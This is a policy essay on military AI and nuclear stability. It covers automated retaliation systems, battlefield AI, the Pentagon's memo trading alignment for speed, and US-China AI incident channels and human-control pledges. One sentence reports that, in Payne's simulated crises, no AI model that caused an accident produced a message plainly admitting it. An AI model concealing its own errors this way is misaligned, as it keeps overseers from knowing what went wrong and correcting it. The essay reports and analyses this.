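The best-known attempt to automate nuclear retaliation is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War without modern AI. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. According to most, if the system detected a nuclear attack, it would try to reach the Soviet General Staff. If it got no answer, it would pass the authority to launch to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order, so people would still have had a part in the launch. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter existed and was on duty. Outsiders do not know whether Russia has since added AI to it.

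Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, later said that it was partly meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who received an unclear warning could switch the system on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if he were killed. That would have eased the pressure to launch on a false alarm, but it also created a risk that the system would register an earthquake or a communications failure as an attack. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system could not deter anyone, whereas the automated threat in Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments had an effect because participants knew about it.

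Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official and one of the two researchers behind those experiments, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less reason it has to use AI dangerously. For example, a hypothetical state that could already retaliate after 99% of possible first strikes would gain at most one percentage point from an automatic launch system, while a state that could retaliate after only 60% would gain up to 40 points. Both would run a similar risk of the system launching by mistake.

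While developing its B-21 bomber, which can carry nuclear weapons, the United States decided against an uncrewed nuclear version, and the general in charge of its bombers said he liked having a "man in the loop". Horowitz expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to be more tempted to automate, because they see their nuclear forces as vulnerable. He adds that autocrats may also want automation because a machine will not refuse an order or join a coup.

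Russia is a harder case because its second strike looks fairly secure. It has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, with missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. Horowitz attributes its interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons mainly to its conventional military weakness, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Former US officials in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* also argue that Russia, unlike the United States, needs automated command. Conventional weakness, fear of losing its leaders in a first strike and distrust of its own officers could each explain Russia's choices, and one country's example is not enough to tell which matters most.

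China would be a better test. It is an autocracy that for decades had a small and vulnerable nuclear force, so under the theory it should be strongly tempted to automate. It has instead endorsed human control of nuclear weapons, but nobody can check that promise. Its growing arsenal may also be reducing the temptation. Horowitz notes in passing that larger arsenals could lessen the need for dangerous uses of AI. If he is right, an agreement that cut arsenals could make automation more attractive to states that felt exposed by the cuts.

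He concedes that there is almost no evidence yet to test these ideas against. He expects the danger to be greatest early on, when people trust a new technology more than it deserves. Accidents may then make them too distrustful, so that they ignore software that could have caught a false alarm.

### AI in the wars in Ukraine and Iran

Conventional war provides more evidence because armies already use AI in it. Kempkey and colleagues describe Ukraine's Avengers system, which scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Russia's Lancet attack drones carry a small commercial computer that recognises targets in the last phase of flight, when jamming may have cut the link to the operator.

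The pressure to skip human checks comes from targets that will move before anyone can finish checking them, and from broken radio links. The number of targets does not create this pressure by itself. Checking each of Avengers' 12,000 weekly targets for one minute would take 200 hours a week, or about five full-time jobs. The Lancet is therefore closer than Avengers to a weapon that chooses its own targets, although Avengers handles far more of them.

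During the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets, which made targeting much faster. On 28 February, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi discusses the strike as a warning against relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. Bad intelligence can also mislead human analysts, so we cannot tell from the deaths alone how much AI added to the danger. But faster targeting leaves less time to discover that the intelligence is wrong.

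Kempkey and colleagues think it close to certain that wars speed the development and spread of military AI. The fighting in Ukraine has cut development cycles from years to months. China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. Lessons from Iranian drones used in Ukraine have been applied to weapons supplied to the Houthis and Hezbollah.

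The United States used a cheap attack drone called LUCAS, modelled on Iran's Shahed, and its Middle East command is now studying the results, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies*. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans in a September speech for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The order of events suggests that the wars influenced these decisions, but cheaper chips and better software would have pushed armies the same way in peacetime.

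Kempkey and colleagues' second claim, that this acceleration makes war between great powers more likely, is much less certain. They point out that cheap drones have inflicted ruinous losses on massed armoured attacks in Ukraine. If AI mostly helps defenders, it could ease the security dilemma. Combat also shows what weapons can do, which should reduce the bluff and guesswork behind the missile gap. AI in nuclear warning is not tested in combat, so false beliefs about it can last much longer.

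### Biological weapons

The US State Department concluded in its April 2024 report on arms-control compliance that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological weapons programmes. It judged that Iran still intended to research such weapons, and said it did not have enough information to determine whether China had eliminated an earlier programme. Russia denies having a biological weapons programme and has accused the United States of military biological work in Ukraine. When Russia asked the UN Security Council to investigate in November 2022, only China voted with it.

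These American judgements rest largely on secret evidence, and American intelligence was badly wrong about Iraq. They are also not evidence that any of the four states uses AI to develop biological weapons. But they show that the mutual suspicion of the 1970s has returned, while inspectors still have no standing right to check for biological weapons.

Most direct studies of AI's effect are about amateurs. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. About 5% of the group with AI models and 7% of the group with ordinary internet access completed a core set of biology tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and the models it used are now more than a year old.

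Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 points to greater concern about newer models. The company treats Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of two risk thresholds, which covers help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons; the higher covers novel ones. Anthropic classified its own product this way to choose safeguards, so the classification is a different sort of evidence from a trial and does not contradict the result for novices.

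Neither finding is good evidence about states. A government can give experienced scientists good laboratories and years to work through failures, so the obstacles that stop a novice may hardly slow a government down. It could also use models without commercial safeguards or train its own on secret data. A more relevant study would measure how much time AI saves experts, but nobody could safely publish the details.

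The Soviet Union built its enormous programme without AI, which suggests that restraint has depended more on what governments want than on what they can do. A state that has already decided to cheat might want AI mainly because it would let a smaller team do the work. A smaller programme would be easier to hide, and innocent states would find it harder to prove that they did not have one.

### Does competition make officials less cautious?

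The clearest statement on speed and risk is a memorandum that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, said military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and instructed officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

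Several of its orders put this into practice:

- The armed forces should be able to use new AI models within 30 days of their public release.
- Officials should remove "blockers" to rapid fielding, a list that includes testing, evaluation and certification.
- A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not set by law.
- Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", so that suppliers cannot impose limits of their own.

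In Hegseth's policy, the US government says openly that it is trading safety for speed, as the teams in the race models do, and gives competition as the reason. The US Navy has since adopted the same position in its AI strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment*. Hegseth's policy has also increased the use of GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform, from 80,000 daily users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, about half of the department's staff.

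The memorandum is weaker evidence about weapons of mass destruction. Its public text does not mention nuclear weapons, and much of the work it covers is office work, where an error might lead only to a bad report. Legal requirements still apply. An order to move faster does not prove that anyone has fielded an unsafe weapon, and the accident records that could show whether anyone has are not public.

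It is also unclear how far a rival is the real cause of the order to take more risk. The memorandum mentions adversaries but never names China or Russia, attributes the race to the pace of American companies, and says that the United States is already ahead. In the Armstrong model, a leader with a comfortable margin can be more cautious, so the order makes sense only if officials think the lead is fragile or the rivalry extremely bitter. Or they may have wanted to cut bureaucracy anyway and found competition a persuasive argument. The memorandum's complaints about outdated rules and diversity policies suggest that this was at least part of the reason.

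Militaries accept considerable risk even without an arms race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, by Paul Scharre, notes that accidents outside war killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all U.S. military deaths in that period. A military used to such losses may field an unreliable system simply because it looks useful.

President Trump has made the competitive argument about AI in general. In September 2026 the head of Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown. The next day, Trump said the United States must not give up its lead over China because "whoever wins with AI wins". He added that winning would help with the risks, according to ChinaTechNews' *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue, Trump downplays the need to slow development* (2026). The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that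 he also called AI companies' warnings "a hoax".

The second remark makes the first harder to interpret. In the race models, a leader accepts a danger they believe is real in order to beat a rival. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary might go just as fast without a rival. Trump has given both reasons, so his statements can't be used to separate the effect of competition from that of disbelief. By November he was also talking about "joint guardrails" with China and saying that "we have to be careful". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that keeping people involved in major military decisions had nothing to do with the competition, which American laboratories still had to win (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

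Chinese official texts show a similar fear of falling behind, but none is known to contain an equivalent of the American instruction to accept more risk. China's 2019 defence white paper warned of "technology surprise" and a growing technological gap between Chinese forces and the world's leading militaries. In 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress that China would develop uncrewed and intelligent combat capabilities faster. Yet in a 2021 position paper sent to the United Nations, China urged states to be prudent with military AI and not to use it to pursue absolute military advantage.

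That paper was written for foreign readers, and China had an obvious interest in slowing the country that was ahead. Its armed forces may have issued blunter orders in private. The Straits Times reports that in September 2026 the Chinese government rejected any slowdown in AI while updating its safety framework, which mainly addresses threats to its political system and infrastructure. Both governments have refused to slow down, but only the American one has said publicly that speed matters more than getting military AI fully under control.

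### Is it an arms race?

Scharre argued in 2021 that there was no AI arms race, partly because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and because spending on it was too small. He also distinguished a race from ordinary modernisation, in which states adopt a new technology because it is useful. When several states do this side by side, Kempkey and colleagues call it "parallel modernization".

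The first objection still applies to much of what the Pentagon is doing. Of the seven leading projects in Hegseth's memorandum, two are for office and general use, including GenAI.mil. But three are for fighting. One of these, Swarm Forge, is about new ways of using AI in combat, and another is about AI agents that would help with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. States can compete over particular weapons even when the technology behind them is general-purpose, as they did over steam-powered warships.

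Spending has grown since Scharre wrote. Scharre cited a Bloomberg Government estimate of $5 billion for AI research in 2020, or 0.7% of the US defence budget. For 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, about 1.3% of a budget of roughly $1 trillion. The categories differ, since the 2026 figure includes the drones themselves, but taken at face value the figures imply growth of about 18% a year. That is above Wallace's 10% threshold for an arms race, although the threshold applies to the whole defence budget, not to one technology.

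Spending on autonomy would have to rise by about 75% in a year to add one percentage point to growth in the whole budget. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, military spending rose in 2024 by 5.7% in the United States, 7% in China and 38% in Russia, after inflation. Only Russia, which was fighting a war, was above the threshold. In January 2026 Trump called for a $1.5 trillion defence budget for 2027, an increase of about half, which would also put the United States far above the threshold, for reasons that go well beyond AI.

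The third objection is the most important, because an arms race requires each side's build-up to drive the other's. Russia and Ukraine clearly meet that condition with drones, since each keeps changing its weapons to defeat the other's defences. The evidence for the United States and China is mixed. Chinese texts present China's build-up as a response to a foreign lead, while the Pentagon puts more weight on what American companies have made possible. If China stopped its build-up, the Pentagon would probably still want most of these systems, though it might not need them within 30 days.

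Nuclear competition looks more like a traditional arms race. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Concern about China's nuclear build-up was one obstacle to extending it. The United States is expanding its missile defences, and France plans to enlarge its arsenal. These developments are not mainly about AI, but by Horowitz's reasoning, a state that fears missile defences or a larger enemy arsenal has more reason to automate its own response.

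Perry World House also argues that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, because they have to change training, doctrine and routines. GenAI.mil's fast growth is weak evidence against this, because opening a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a warning system around one. Slow adoption in the nuclear forces would leave time to find faults. In his memorandum, Hegseth tries to remove that delay from the rest of the military.

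Scharre saw risks in the competition even though he did not consider it an arms race. He warned that states could cut corners on testing if they believed they were in a race, and that each might automate more just to keep up with the other's speed. Financial markets have a similar problem when automated trading makes prices collapse within minutes, but regulators can halt trading. Scharre points out that no authority can do the same for states, which would have to agree on a way to stop. Five years after his warning, the Pentagon used the phrase "AI arms race" in a memorandum that also listed testing among the obstacles to remove.

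## Communication between rivals: hotlines, incident channels and pledges of human control

Lonergan (2026) explains in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that confidence-building measures aim to make rivals more transparent to each other and to help them talk. If a government announces a missile test in advance, its rival's radar operators can match the launch to the notice. If something unannounced happens, a hotline lets the rival ask about it before its leaders have to act. Advance notice is an easy way to reduce false alarms. In the worked example of two peaceful states, fewer false alarms made restraint much more likely.

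A hotline or incident channel doesn't need enforcement as long as both sides want to avoid the same accident. It offers little protection against a state that wants a confrontation, and may even help that state by giving it a way to send false notices or denials.

### The Cold War hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Americans needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963, and it opened on 30 August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because leaders are less likely to misunderstand written text and have more time to think about it.

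The Six-Day War of June 1967 was the first serious test of the hotline between Washington and Moscow, and President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about 20 messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought that the United States was joining the war. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved a fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

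Leaders can lie on a hotline. In December 1979 Jimmy Carter used the hotline to Moscow to protest about the invasion of Afghanistan, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the Soviet troops, who had just killed the Afghan president. Carter said publicly that the explanation was false. The hotline was working throughout the war scare of 1983 but did not remove Soviet fears of a surprise attack.

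The case for the hotline therefore depends on a few episodes like that of the *Liberty*, in which a message plausibly prevented a misunderstanding, though nobody can show that war would have followed without it. The specialists surveyed by Williams and colleagues still ranked a crisis network first among six measures, but their answers are opinions about the same limited evidence.

### Rules for ships at sea

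The Incidents at Sea Agreement is easier to assess because the events it addresses are frequent enough to count. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships and aircraft regularly harassed each other. An American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in May 1967, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. In May 1972 the two navies agreed not to stage mock attacks on each other's ships, to signal before certain manoeuvres, and to give notice of dangerous activities on the high seas. Their officers also met every year to review incidents.

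Sean Lynn-Jones reported in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985) that serious incidents between the US and Soviet navies fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the year to June 1983. Improved relations between the superpowers by 1972 might explain a fall in the first few years, but they cannot easily explain why incidents were still much rarer in 1983, when relations were very bad. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement probably deserves some of the credit, although changes in where and how the navies operated may also have contributed.

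The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement worked when neither side wanted a collision. But in February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea. The captains understood each other, but their governments disagreed about whether the American ships had a right to be there.

American experience with China supports the same conclusion. In 2014 and 2015, the two countries agreed on similar rules for encounters at sea and in the air. The Pentagon nevertheless counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. After a summit that November, it reported far fewer. The rules had not changed, so the wishes of China's leaders probably mattered more than the text.

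*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on naval incident agreements. Such an agreement would suit uncrewed ships and aircraft, because a captain can see a drone come too close and complain about it at the next annual meeting. It would be less useful for warning or targeting software, because a rival cannot see most of the errors such software makes and so could not raise them.

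### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At the same November 2023 summit, the United States and China agreed to restore high-level military contacts and open talks on AI, according to NDTV's *Biden Calls Xi "Dictator" After Meeting To Strike Deals On Fentanyl, AI*. Officials held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) discusses this statement.

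The Lima statement is narrower than the promise in the 2022 American nuclear review, which also covers actions that inform a president's decision. Under the Lima wording, software could detect an attack, estimate how likely it was to be real and recommend a response, as long as a person then decided. The United States has since gone further at home with its defence act for 2025, which calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes.

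Progress then stalled for more than a year. China raised AI as a possible area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but the two leaders did not discuss it in depth and no talks followed, according to CNAS (2026). After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported.

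The most specific agreement came from Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to its fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The next exchange in the dialogue was due by November.

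China described the same two items as an AI dialogue and a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The Chinese account of the leaders' meeting, which Lonergan quotes, also states that "AI must be kept under human control" and that the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse.

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" but kept using "artificial intelligence". The difference is probably harmless as long as both sides use the names to mean the same thing, but many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far beyond human ability. An official who read the term that way might not report a fault in an ordinary targeting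 program.

A bigger gap is that the governments have not said what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Trump also said that the United States was ahead by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was talking about American technology in general, but an honest incident report may have to reveal something about the system that failed.

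The US and Chinese militaries have been working on a separate channel. In August the commanders responsible for the waters around Taiwan on each side held their first in-person talks in two years. In September the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. A working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed extra channels for managing a crisis and ways to exchange information quickly. The Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

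By 11 November, Bessent said that the AI dialogue had begun and that the governments were establishing the warning channel. He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Shared testing methods could address unsafe weapons as well as misunderstandings if they were applied to military systems, but Bessent spoke only of advanced models.

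### The Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. Xi said that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control at all times, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account included promises of greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for the relationship as a whole. News reports of the meeting mention neither a working incident channel nor a signed military memorandum.

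Vladimir Putin joined them later that day, in the first meeting of all three leaders. They jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration set no timetable, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Greek news site Newsbomb, which published the full text, noted that it did not mention AI.

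Ronald Reagan used the sentence about nuclear war in 1984 and repeated it with the Soviet Union in 1985, as Ozimek (2026) recounts in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*. The three countries behind the Shenzhen statement also signed a joint statement containing it in January 2022, with Britain and France. The 2022 statement, which the Russian news agency TASS published in full, went further than the Shenzhen one, because each government also said it intended to strengthen its own measures against unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and Putin put his nuclear forces on a special alert.

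None of the agreements from Lima to Shenzhen limits a weapon, lets either side check what the other is doing, or sets a penalty for breaking a promise. Lonergan similarly says the dialogue and the incident channel would not restrain either country's AI or change the balance between them. The lack of such constraints makes these measures easy to accept for two governments that have refused to slow down. It also means their value depends almost entirely on how officials behave when something has gone wrong and being honest is embarrassing.

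### What counts as human control?

In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), published shortly before the September summit, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed ways to make these promises more specific. Both take part in an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts that has met since 2019. Neither government has publicly endorsed their proposals, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

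Sisson argues that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on a rival's nuclear command systems or its most important infrastructure. Jiang proposes explicit red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because countries could otherwise use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy.

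Jiang's worry about definitions is justified, because governments with very different procedures could all say that a person made the decision to use nuclear weapons. Suppose three governments have promised that a person will decide. In the first, officers compare the software's alarm with the raw radar data before they advise the president. In the second, the president sees only an alarm with a confidence score and has two minutes to decide. In the third, the president switches on an automatic system like Perimeter at the start of a crisis, and the system handles every later step.

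Official statements on autonomous weapons already show how loosely a pledge of human control can be worded. The Pentagon's rules require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate can vary with the weapon. China has told other governments that it considers autonomous weapons unacceptable if they have every feature on a list, including that nobody can stop them once they start. Few armies would want a weapon they couldn't stop, so the Chinese position rules out very little.

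Since August 2024 the experts in the unofficial dialogue have published parallel American and Chinese lists of definitions. They had added ten terms by January 2026, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). Each side can learn from the lists what the other means, though the lists do not settle disagreements. Jiang, in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, thinks that researchers must study more real military uses before they can say what meaningful human control means in practice. That research will be slow because both militaries keep most of those uses secret.

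The governments may also prefer to be vague. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two accounts of the May summit and found that both used the phrase "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. She called this a "mutually useful ambiguity". It helps politicians who need an agreement to announce, but it could be dangerous in a crisis if one side thought the other had broken a promise that the other did not think it had made.

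Officers in either military may trust a machine too much, especially under stress, so the two countries' interests clearly overlap on this part of human control. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) argues that both sides should formally acknowledge the danger because neither can assume it is immune. Exchanging training methods would give away few secrets, and each side would benefit if the other's officers learned to question a false alarm.

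### An intrusion that its owner calls an accident

Suppose an American AI system that probes foreign networks strays into the computers that link China's leaders to their missile forces, and Chinese technicians find it. Washington calls on the new hotline and says that nobody ordered the intrusion. China has no obvious reason to believe this, because a government that had attacked on purpose would say the same thing.

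The call might achieve little, as a hypothetical example shows. Before the call, Chinese officials think there is a 30% chance that the intrusion was an accident. If guilty and innocent governments are equally likely to call and claim an accident, the estimate should stay at 30%. If innocent governments call only 60% of the time, because they are embarrassed or still checking what happened, while guilty ones call 90% of the time, the call should lower the estimate to (0.3 × 0.6)/(0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9), or 22%.

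To be believed, the United States would have to do something that a deliberate attacker would hate to do, such as shutting the system down, handing over the record of the system's instructions, and revealing how it got in so that China could close the gap. An attacker would hate to do this because it would lose its access to the network. If innocent governments did this 80% of the time and guilty ones 10%, the probability that the intrusion was an accident would rise from 30% to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.07), or 77%.

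Even if the intrusion was an accident, sharing the records would expose secret American methods to the United States' main rival, and US intelligence agencies would resist. China might also suspect that the records were forged, or that the Americans had revealed one way into the network and kept another secret. Even if China accepted the explanation, its leaders might still not know whether their orders would reach the missiles. To regain confidence in their ability to launch a second strike, they would have to check the network or switch to another one, which takes time.

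An early call would be more useful than a detailed one. If the United States reported the intrusion before China had found it, the call would be strong evidence of an accident, because an undetected attacker gains little by announcing itself. But the United States would have to notice the mistake and want to admit it. In Payne's simulated crises, none of the models that had an accident produced a message plainly admitting it.

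On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said it had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had the wrong location. It apologised, sent a senior diplomat to Beijing with a detailed explanation, paid $32.5 million in compensation, and later dismissed a CIA officer. The Chinese government called the explanation unconvincing. The two presidents already had a hotline, but Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call for about a week.

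China has cut or ignored military channels several times since. In August 2022 it suspended several of them after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, when the United States was dealing with a Chinese balloon over its territory, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls. In November 2023 the two countries' leaders agreed to reopen the channels, but UA.News describes the contacts that followed as limited. Breaking off contact is a way to show anger, so a channel to the Chinese military is most likely to fail when the two countries need it.

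Some Chinese strategists have a more principled objection. They compare crisis channels to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed, and fear that American forces would operate closer to China if they thought accidents were less dangerous. Safer technology can make a race more dangerous by the same mechanism in Stafford and colleagues' model. The effect may be real, but it applies less to AI incidents because a state does not choose where its software malfunctions.

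Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, attributes the silence to bureaucracy: nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer", as The Straits Times quotes her. The experts behind the new proposals expect an AI incident to leave leaders only minutes, and a faster hotline would not speed up the Chinese leadership's decision.

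Jiang's proposed hotline is a partial answer. A government could use it to say that an operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating. The third message is the easiest to send early, because it admits nothing and leaders could authorise a duty officer to send it without asking anyone. It would not prove innocence, but it might persuade the other side to wait. It is doubtful that China would give a junior officer that much freedom, and the memorandum the two militaries are preparing would be the natural place to settle the question.

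Reporting small incidents might also build trust in the channel. If each side routinely reported minor malfunctions that the other could confirm, that record would make a later claim about a serious malfunction more credible. The naval officers who met every year after 1972 built up that kind of record. States therefore have good reason to define "incident" broadly, so that their first message on the channel is not about a nuclear command network.

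Both proposed red lines concern who starts an attack on nuclear command, so a cyberattack ordered by a general would not violate them. They could also make accidents harder to admit. If the United States had promised that only people could start such attacks, it could not report that an AI had started one without admitting that it had broken its promise. Making prompt reporting a separate duty, and not punishing states for it, would lessen this problem.

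### Pledges beyond Washington and Beijing

At least four of the nine nuclear-armed states have pledged to keep people in control of nuclear use, but the pledges differ in strength. In 2022 Britain and France joined the United States in promising human control over the actions that inform or carry out a nuclear decision. China has accepted only the narrower wording agreed in Lima. As in the models of unenforced talk, a state that planned to automate nuclear use would also have good reason to make such a promise.

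Pledges can still have an effect inside a government. An officer who thinks a new system goes too far can cite one, and a law such as the American defence act gives Congress a reason to ask questions. These effects are weaker where officers and legislators cannot safely challenge their leaders.

The United States was one of only eight countries to vote against the 2025 UN resolution on AI in nuclear command. US policy already requires human control, so the vote is poor evidence that the country wants to automate nuclear command. A year earlier, the General Assembly had passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Talks about autonomous weapons had broader support than language about nuclear forces, which several nuclear powers and their allies did not want the Assembly to discuss. Neither resolution is binding.

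A series of international summits on military AI has lost support from the countries that matter most:

- At The Hague in 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use.
- In Seoul in 2024, a similar number endorsed a more specific plan that included human control of nuclear weapons. The United States signed it and China did not.
- In the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration. Neither the United States nor China was among them.

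The United States also leads the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which 60 countries have endorsed. An early version in 2023 included a sentence asking governments to keep human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version omits it. China and Russia have not endorsed the declaration, so it mostly builds confidence among friendly countries.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block a result. In November 2026 they agreed on a mandate for further work, which sets out what diplomats will work on but does not restrict any weapon. The head of the UN's disarmament research institute told the South China Morning Post that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic at present. He thought that countries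 broadly agreed on principles, including human control over the use of force and keeping AI out of nuclear command. The votes and missing signatures suggest that countries agree less than he thought, at least when the principles are put in writing.

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed it. It could still help in a crisis like the one above, because a company may be the first to learn that a model has behaved in a way nobody intended. The company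 would then have to alert its government, which would have to alert the rival, and the Paris Call does not bind either government.

### The end of New START

The United States and Russia lost a channel for communicating about nuclear weapons when New START expired in February 2026, while governments were setting up new channels for AI. The treaty came into force in 2011 and limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Ozimek reports that American officials want China in any new treaty because the Pentagon expects it to have about 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade. China has refused, saying its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

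Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons in its first 12 years, nearly six a day. Each side could check the other's notifications against its own satellite images, and inspectors could check some of them on the ground. Russia stopped sending most of these notifications when it suspended its participation in February 2023. An AI incident channel would start with no history of verified messages, and satellites could confirm very little of what was sent through it.

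Some states still give notice of missile launches without the treaty. A 1988 agreement commits the United States and Russia to notify each other before they launch long-range missiles. In September 2024 China warned the United States before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, although no agreement between them required it. The Pentagon welcomed the notice and said it reduced the risk of a misunderstanding. Both countries had a reason to want the notice, because American sensors would detect the launch anyway. A government that changes the software in its warning system does not have this reason to give notice, because its rival will probably never find out about the change.

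## Limits, inspection and threats of sabotage: the proposals not yet tried

Hotlines and pledges do not remove any weapons. Some researchers want governments to go further by ending the race, accepting limits on what they build, with inspections, or threatening to sabotage any rival that gets too far ahead. Rival states have not yet tried any of this with AI, so the evidence comes from arguments, models and agreements about other weapons.

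### The argument against racing

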